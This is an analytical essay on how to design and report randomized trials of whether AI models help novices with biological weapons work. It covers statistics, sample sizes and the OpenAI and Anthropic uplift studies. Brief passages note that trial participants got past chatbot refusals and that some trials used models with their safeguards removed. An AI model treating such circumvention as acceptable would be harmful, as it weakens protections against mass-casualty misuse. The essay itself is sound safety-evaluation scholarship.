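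A report should also say whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, low uplift may only mean that the model refused to help, and the risk could rise as soon as someone got around the refusals. With the safeguards off, the trial is a better test of what the model can do, but it may overstate how much help an ordinary user would get. Safeguards probably had little effect in *LLM Novice Uplift*, because 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

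Training participants to use AI can raise the treatment arm's results, especially if they don't already know, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such training might accidentally teach some biology too. If only the treatment arm is trained, the measured effect would include the effect of learning that biology. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to arms. When a report doesn't mention training or earlier experience with AI, readers can't tell whether participants were new to AI as well as to biology.

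A report should state how participants were paid, because readers may otherwise mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat. Most of the people who did the written tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift* earned an hourly wage with no bonus, which the researchers cite as a reason to trust that they followed the rules. The lack of a bonus also gave them less reason to persist with hard questions.

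### Scoring, blinding and dropouts

Researchers can usually test only one or two ways of reaching a goal, and a model that doesn't help with those may help with others. The materials they give participants can also affect the result. For one virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift*, participants in both arms received the published paper that described the key method. The control arm scored 58% and the treatment arm 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that AI doesn't help novices in virology, although in the same study novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5% without it.

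A report needs to name the measure it uses to compare success rates. The study's main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with AI were roughly 3.5 times as accurate (the risk ratio). The two ratios are fairly close here because success was rare. If a model raised success from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4 but the risk ratio only 1.6.

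Graders who know which participants had AI may mark them more generously or more harshly. Hiding names may not be enough for written work, because a grader could often guess who had AI from the answers themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Laboratory samples are easier to disguise, and Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both arms before testing them.

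Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, because there is no placebo for one. Those without one may become discouraged, and those with one may try harder because they expect to succeed. Some of the measured effect may come from these expectations. Participants' opinions of how much the AI helped are especially weak evidence, as METR's study of developers showed.

Dropouts can make a model appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose each arm starts with 50 people and 10 in each succeed, but 20 people leave the control arm and only 5 leave the treatment arm. The success rate is 20% in both arms if everyone is counted, but 33% without AI and 22% with it if only those who stayed are counted, so the model seems to have lowered the success rate. A report should give the number who left each arm and explain how the researchers counted them. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm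 did significantly better at growing cells among people who attended nearly every session, but not among everyone assigned.

### When participants use the model badly

A low result can mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, or that participants failed to elicit it. *LLM Novice Uplift* offers evidence of the second problem. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42% and 61%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some probably replaced a correct answer with their own. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. However, part of the gap arises because the comparison uses the best model, which participants could not have identified in advance.

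People can also improve on what a model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, the assisted novices scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, which may account for some of their lead.

Running the model alone on the same task is a useful addition to an uplift trial. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The model's own virology protocols had an average of 4.0 critical errors, and the protocols people wrote with its help had 4.3, so better use of the model would probably not have helped much on that task. If the model had made far fewer errors alone, the trial would have underestimated what a more skilled user could achieve.

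Participants' experience with the model affects how long a reassuring result remains valid. A trial with inexperienced users may correctly estimate how much the model helps such people today, but they could become much better at using it within months, even if the model never changes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers often confuse how much a model helps people now with how much it could help them later. The later effect matters most for models with public weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

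A chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so laboratory trials have no model-alone score for comparison. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much participants used AI and how well they did at cell culture, but the heavy users may have been the ones having trouble. Participants' conversations with the model are more revealing than how much they used it. If they asked the right question and got a wrong answer, the model limited the result. If they never asked, or ignored good advice, a more experienced user might have succeeded with the same model.

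## Sample size and what a trial result can show

Researchers choose the number of participants before a trial starts, based on a guess about how many people will succeed in each arm. If the guess is too optimistic, the trial may be too small to detect the effect it was meant to find. A report should therefore give the guess as well as the number of participants.

### How many people a trial needs

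For a comparison of two success rates, a standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the expected success rate without AI and p₂ is the expected rate with it. The value of a depends on how much evidence the researchers want before they conclude that AI helps. In a one-sided 5% test, they look only for an improvement and accept a 5% chance of finding one when AI makes no difference, and a is 1.645. The value of b depends on the power they want. For 90% power it is 1.282, which makes (a + b)² about 8.56.

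Hong and colleagues chose this test and this power for the Active Site trial. They expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. For those rates, the formula gives about 72 people per arm (8.56 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216²), close to the 75 they aimed for.

Forecasters expected less of the participants. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The table shows how many people the trial would have needed under different assumptions.

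| Success without AI | Success with AI | Source of the figures | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | The researchers' plan | 72 |
| 12% | 27% | Median forecast | 115 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | The control arm's actual rate, doubled | 350 |

The required sample size depends most on the difference between the two rates, because the formula squares it. When a task is hard and few people succeed, even a doubling of the success rate is a small difference, so detecting it takes a large trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 470 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 21. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants. Split evenly between two arms, that would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but too few for any row of the table.

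### The Active Site trial

The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to work with AI and the internet, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

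The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Task | Planned success, without and with AI | Actual success, without and with AI |
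|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The researchers based their plan on pilot tests and expert advice. They were nearly right about how many people would grow cells without AI, but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, the only one of the three tasks where the AI arm did worse. The virologists in the forecasting survey were even further off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it for all three tasks. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

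Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 successes (17% of its members) for the difference to reach significance at the 5% level on the test the trial used.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

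The trial's P value was 0.76. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur 76% of the time. The data give no reason to think that AI helped, but they don't rule out a benefit. If AI had raised the true success rate to 10%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would still occur about one time in ten.

The confidence interval for the difference between the arms is more informative than the P value. It runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This is good evidence against the 22-point gain the researchers planned for and the 15-point gain forecasters expected, but not against a doubling of the success rate, which would be a gain of only 6.6 points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result well when it says the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

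A developer that wants to claim more than this has to decide before the trial what size of effect would be too small to matter. It can then test whether the data rule out a larger effect, an approach related to equivalence testing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) recommends considering such tests when researchers expect little or no effect. It also recommends stating in advance the smallest effect the researchers could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice.

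Suppose AI makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed in both arms. A trial would need about 105 people per arm to have a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points or more, again with a one-sided 5% test. Ruling out a gain of 5 points or more would take about 420 per arm. The Active Site result would support a claim that the gain was under 10 points, but not that it was under 5.

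Developers could choose this limit by asking how much a given result would change estimates of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. These are only opinions about a rare event, but they suggest that forecasters would take a 20-point gain seriously while still thinking such an outbreak unlikely.

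Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the actual result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A trial that finds no significant effect can therefore be useful, provided people had expected a large one.

The control arm's result also makes the next trial easier to plan. The METR (2026) essay on the trial gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. With a control rate of 6.6%, detecting that gain would take about 88 people per arm, slightly more than Active Site had. But the forecasters expected AI-assisted success to reach only 11% in a 2030 repeat of the trial. If they are right and the control rate stays the same, detecting this smaller gain would take about 700 people per arm.

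### The preregistered result and later analyses

Researchers who preregister a trial record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they know the results. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking one. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants began work, and the detailed statistical plan later, but before they learned which participants had AI.

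The researchers replaced the statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. After the trial ended, they also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to make more. They made both changes before they could compare the arms, so they could not have chosen them to favor either arm. A report should give the dates of such changes, because readers cannot otherwise tell that they came before the comparison. Gipiškis and colleagues add that researchers who change a measure during a study should report the results under both versions.

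The preregistered plan also included separate tests of individual tasks. Growing cells came closest to a significant result, with 69% success in the AI arm and 55% in the control arm (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues did not correct for running several tests, reasoning that each task requires a different skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so a significant result on one of the four would have been weaker evidence than the same result in a trial with only one test.

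After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined the data from all five of the trial's tasks, including a pipetting exercise and an RNA measurement. Their statistical model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helps.

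The preregistered ratio of 0.79 concerns success at all three core tasks, while the later estimate of 1.4 is for one typical task, so the two do not contradict each other. The statistical model's estimate for completing the three core tasks is 1.32, well above the observed 0.79, because it draws on the tasks where the AI arm did better. This is a reasonable way to use limited data, and three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the main outcome proved uninformative, and they label it post hoc. A developer that reported only "novices were 1.4 times as successful with AI" would be presenting the less reliable of the two results as the trial's finding.

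The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI arm was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI arm start a task, that arm can lead at every step that follows. A separate model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is moderate evidence that AI helps novices make progress, and a trial that measured only final success would have missed it.

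### Recoding one step

One of the 22 steps was requesting the correct materials for assembling DNA. In the AI arm, Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if AI had told almost everyone what to use, and most had then failed at the bench because they lacked practical skill.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later checked what participants had used. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. According to the participants' laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could still have succeeded, instead of 56.

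| Original coding | People | Recoded from notebooks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | Requested materials | 60 |
| Requested the correct materials | 56 | Used the correct materials and method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | Completed the task | 12 |
| Success after the previous step | 21% | Success after the previous step | 41% |

The main result is the same under either coding, because Hong and colleagues judged final success from the DNA that participants produced. But the coding changes the explanation for novices' failures, and therefore the forecast for newer models. A more knowledgeable chatbot may not help novices much if they fail because they are clumsy at the bench, but it could prevent failures caused by a chatbot's wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made,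 and that they handle poorly written questions better.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used the right materials and method and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 people who got the choice right may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest the success rate could be. The figures come only from the AI arm, so they help explain why its members failed but don't measure how much AI helped them.

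Hong and colleagues noticed part of the problem, reporting that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. They also reported that the AI arm made its first requests sooner than the control arm but requested correct materials at about the same rate. Still, a count of 56 out of 60 made the models' advice look better than it was.

A report can prevent this kind of misreading by defining each step by what participants did and naming the records researchers used to score it. "Requested the correct materials" could mean that a participant's list included the right items, or that it included only those items. "Used only the correct materials in the final attempt, according to the notebook" is much less ambiguous.

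The reanalysis was possible because the trial had kept participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend collecting chat logs and publishing each participant's data with identifying details removed. Publishing this data is riskier for a trial about making viruses, because the conversations may contain advice useful to an attacker. A developer could instead give outside researchers access under a confidentiality agreement and state in its report who had access and what they could see.

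### Five people in each arm

Some researchers think that trials like these should not aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The work took three days, and everyone could try twice.

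The apparent effect of AI depends heavily on which outcome the reader looks at.

| Definition of success | Internet only | With o1 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

A developer could truthfully report either that AI tripled the success rate or that AI raised it by a third. Neither difference is close to significant. With five people per arm, even 5 successes with AI against 2 without it would not be significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success rates in both arms and may have hidden some of AI's effect.

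Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They don't claim to have measured the AI's effect themselves. They would prefer that researchers record in detail where people go wrong and how they respond to the AI's advice. They also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, so that researchers can see how everyone does on every part.

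The researchers' observations show the value of this approach. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Participants found the video and voice features distracting and went back to reading text. With o1, some complained that the long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not capture these details, which could help a developer decide which kinds of advice to restrict. The researchers suggest, for example, that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

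The pilot is much less informative about how common any of these problems are. If none of five people has a particular difficulty, up to 45% of similar people could still have it. For larger studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that sets the size of the treatment arm by how easily an attacker would give up. If an attacker has a 1% chance of quitting after a failure, the arm should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people. One success in the treatment arm would also not show that AI caused it, because the same person might have succeeded without AI.

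### Significance levels and release decisions

Gipiškis and colleagues, by contrast, want a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims that AI causes an effect. They argue that the field is young, that researchers have many choices in how they analyze the data, and that an early false positive could set a bad precedent. They would relax the standard for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm. They also prefer to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than sort results into significant and nonsignificant.

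The stricter level requires about 74% more people for the same power, if researchers keep a one-sided test. The Active Site plan would have needed about 125 people per arm instead of 72, and detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 600 instead of 350. Most published trials would need a much larger budget or would have a much greater chance of missing a real effect.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards only if a trial finds that its model gives novices a statistically significant benefit. If the model doubles their success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial the size of Active Site's has about a 39% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, but only about an 11% chance at the 0.5% level. The stricter threshold, meant to prevent exaggerated claims about AI, would make the developer more likely to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

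The stricter level has the opposite effect if the developer has to show that its model is safe. Suppose the developer may leave out the safeguards only if the trial rules out a gain of 5 points or more. A model that doubles success would then rarely pass, and even more rarely at the stricter level. But many harmless models would fail too. With 76 people per arm, a model that makes no difference would have about a 34% chance of passing at the 5% level and about 9% at the 0.5% level.

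The claim a developer has to prove matters more than the significance level. A level of 0.005 is sensible for a company that advertises its model as helping scientists, since customers lose money if the claim is false, and for one that claims its model gives attackers no meaningful help. It is a poor standard for deciding when to start worrying, because evidence of danger can justify precautions long before it amounts to proof.

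Romero-Severson and colleagues avoid this problem by rejecting the idea that uplift studies must give a single answer. They write that the use of these studies in regulation and design is "not currently a 'go/no-go' situation". That position is hard to accept under developers' own frameworks, because a company that ties its safeguards to a capability threshold has to decide whether the model has reached it, even when the evidence is mixed. Detailed observations can inform the decision, but the company can interpret almost any set of them as reassuring unless it says beforehand which ones would count as a warning.

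Observations are most useful inside a large randomized trial. Active Site's control arm made it possible to estimate how much AI helped, and the notebooks showed that many people in the AI arm had used the wrong materials. Romero-Severson and colleagues favor running one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, and turning the points where AI makes a difference into benchmarks that developers can run on every new model.

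A company also needs time to act on the result. The METR essay says that recent classifiers that block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and to consider in advance which results would lead them to switch the safeguards on.

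## Uplift trials in developers' reports, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described what the company believed was the largest trial yet of whether AI gives people better information about making biological threats. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants completed five written research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and did no laboratory work.

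OpenAI told participants in the internet-only arm that they would be disqualified for using any generative AI, including AI answers in search engines. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones while a proctor watched their screens. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Participants had five hours but took a median of about three, and only two failed to finish.

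On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and students 0.25 points more. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The students' smaller gains may reflect their model's safeguards more than their inexperience. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

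### One test or fifty

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction. It did not specify which group it meant, but it more likely meant the experts, whose gain was larger.

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks and two groups, making 50 comparisons in all. If AI made no difference, 50 tests at the 5% level would still produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, each result needed a P value below 0.001 to be significant.

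A stricter significance threshold makes the trial much less sensitive. With 25 people in each arm, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the gain has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI warned that its sample could reveal only very large effects, and that standard methods guard against false alarms when the worse mistake in this field is to miss a real danger.

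A developer that ran 50 tests and reported only the significant ones would mislead its readers. But the main question here was a single one, whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate overall. If OpenAI had preregistered total accuracy for each group as its main outcome, it would have needed to correct for two tests instead of 50. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results is less convincing.

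OpenAI's summary of the trial, that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", matters more than the correction. A non-significant result doesn't set an upper limit on the effect. If the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, just small enough to make the uncorrected test significant, the 95% interval for their gain would run from about −0.1 to 1.9 points. OpenAI had not decided how large a gain would be worrying, so readers can't tell whether 1.9 points counts as mild. It did treat a score of 8 out of 10 as grounds for increased concern, and more experts reached that score with GPT-4, though the difference was again not significant.

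### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic tied its trials more closely to a decision about safeguards. In early 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons capable of mass casualties. To help judge whether a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic asked people to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

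For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic tested its own employees and outside participants from a contractor, Sepal. The outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while the employees averaged 27% and 57%. The ratio of assisted to unassisted scores was about 2.1 in both groups, so testing employees, which can exaggerate uplift, made little difference to the ratio here.

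Anthropic had preregistered an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign that a model had reached ASL-3, and the group's average was well below that. But one employee who used the model scored 91%, and a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, which is reassuring but also shows that a high score doesn't mean a plan would work.

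Three months later, Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares what the two companies disclosed about their trials.

| | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 biologists, 50 students | Number not stated | Groups of 8 to 10 |
| Source | US citizens and permanent residents who passed a background check | Anthropic employees, Sepal contractors | SepalAI and Mercor contractors |
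| Random assignment | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time | Up to 5 hours | 12 hours over two days | Up to two days |
| Control arm | Internet, with generative AI banned | Basic internet resources | Basic internet resources |
| Model version | No refusals for experts, standard for students | Several snapshots, safeguards removed | Safeguards removed; early snapshot of Sonnet 4 |
| Graders unaware of who had AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
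| Result | Accuracy gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 | 24% without and 50% with (Sepal), 27% and 57% (employees) | 25% without, 63% with Opus 4, 42% with Sonnet 4 |
| Uncertainty | Significance tests | ±9 to ±21 points, meaning not stated | ±11 to ±13 points, meaning not stated |
| Decision rule | Score of 8 treated as concerning, no rule for the size of the gain | 80% average; ratios of 2.8 and 5 | Ratios of 2.8 and 5, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 |

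The phrase "basic internet resources" doesn't specify whether the control group could read the AI answers in search results. It is also unclear whether Anthropic assigned people at random, which matters a great deal because two or three unusually able people in one group of nine could shift its average by several points.

Paskov and colleagues complain that published uplift results often omit important details because of safety concerns, and they name Anthropic. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could learn from Deloitte's rubric which steps matter most. Anthropic also shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. But most of the gaps in the table have nothing to do with weapons, and they include details nobody could misuse, such as the number of participants and the definition of a plus-minus sign.

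### What Opus 4's result could support

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, risk would remain acceptable if the average score with a model was at most 2.8 times the control group's, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53, and those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70.

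How much the trial shows about either limit depends on what "±" means. Scientists use the sign for at least three things: the standard deviation of individual scores, the standard error of the average, and the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. For a ratio R of two averages, m₁ with the model and m₀ without it, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

R × exp(±1.96 × √((SE₁/m₁)² + (SE₀/m₀)²))

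where SE₁ and SE₀ are the standard errors of the two averages. If ±13 is already a standard error, it goes straight into the formula. If it is the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error is 13/√9, or 4.3 points, and with so few people the multiplier should be about 2.1 instead of 1.96.

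| If "±" means | 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio | 95% interval for Sonnet 4's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The estimate for Opus 4 was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8, but every version of the interval includes 2.8, so the trial could not establish that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic published no interval, but it also judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3, and it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards.

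The missing definition of "±" matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards because it concluded the model did not meet the ASL-3 bar. If "±" means a standard deviation, the whole interval is below the limit of 2.8 and the trial supports the decision. Under either other reading, the trial alone does not rule out a ratio above the limit. Anthropic also had other evidence. For example, Deloitte questioned each model for three days and judged Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that the trial used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so the released model's ratio may be higher than 1.70. It planned more testing but did not expect the decision to change.

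The two ratios share one control group, so if those eight to ten people happened to be weak, both ratios overstate how much the models help.

No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4. The alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, is also out of reach if it means a difference of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible difference was 75. It is reachable if it means an average score of 80%, the bar Anthropic had preregistered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic derived the limits from an analysis of real attacks, in which very few people would succeed unaided, so large ratios are possible. To be cautious, it also applied them to a written test, which it described as a much weaker stand-in for the real thing. The lower limit still works on such a test,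 but a ratio of 5 is impossible whenever the control group averages more than 20%.

Changes to the rubric can also move a model relative to these limits. Deloitte updated the rubric between the two trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53 under the new version. If the change affected Opus 4 in the same proportion, its ratio under the old rubric would have been about 3.5, well over 2.8. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the choice of rubric can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic was right to report the older model's regraded figure, because comparing Opus 4's 2.53 with the original 2.1 would have made the improvement look much smaller than it was.

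Deloitte's views strongly influenced the whole assessment. Its staff graded the trial, questioned the models as experts, wrote a set of questions about biological weapons and helped develop the long virology tasks. If the firm misjudged what holds attackers back, all of these tests could be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between tests from unconnected groups would be.

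Outsiders broadly accepted the decision on Opus 4 but doubted the evidence. Epoch AI concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons. It still considered the precautions largely justified, because the tests left the danger plausible. It thought that trials with physical laboratory work were probably needed to settle the main objections. The Active Site trial later tested participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect for the models of mid-2025.

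### From novices to expert teams

Anthropic said it used an internet-only control because AI's usefulness has to be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. By 2026 the most accessible alternative to a new model was often an older one, which may be why the Mythos Preview trial added an arm with an older model. The trial also counted critical errors, and that count is a better guide to whether a protocol would work than a percentage of marks.

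Another trial showing that Anthropic's newer models help novices would also not lead to a new decision, because these models already come with safeguards against giving that help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model in two configurations. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. A trial therefore has to specify the configuration, since results with Mythos would overstate the help that an ordinary Fable user gets with dangerous work.

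The open question for Mythos 5.2 was whether it had reached the upper threshold, which covers novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants, some of them experts working in teams. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

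These figures are people's opinions about what would have happened without the model, not measurements of a group that worked without it. Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, so if the work took the full 16 hours, the graders' estimate would imply that the model made people about seven and a half times as fast. But a long report full of computer analysis takes a long time to reproduce whether or not its central idea is good, and no submission with any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The jump from 8.4 days to 15 may therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 produces more analysis without bringing a team much closer to a result that works. This reading fits Anthropic's finding that the model was highly capable at literature review and computation but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

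Participants may also underrate what they could have managed alone, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

A randomized comparison with Opus 5.5 would be better evidence, but it would be hard to run with so few experts. If the 16 people in one scenario worked in pairs, there would be eight teams, or four per arm. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were about two standard deviations, a very large effect. A more practical design might give every team two comparable problems and randomly choose which one it works on with the newer model, so that each team serves as its own comparison.

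Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the upper threshold, but complained that readers don't know what number would have meant it had. He doubted that this method would catch a sudden advance before the model's release. A rise in the published feasibility scores could be one warning sign. A submission with a feasibility score of 7 would be far more worrying than one that would take 30 days to reproduce. Anthropic could say in advance what feasibility score would change its decision, as it did with the 80% bar in 2025.

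Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A reader comparing the company's judgments of two models needs to know which version of the threshold Anthropic applied to each.

### Asking employees how much AI speeds them up

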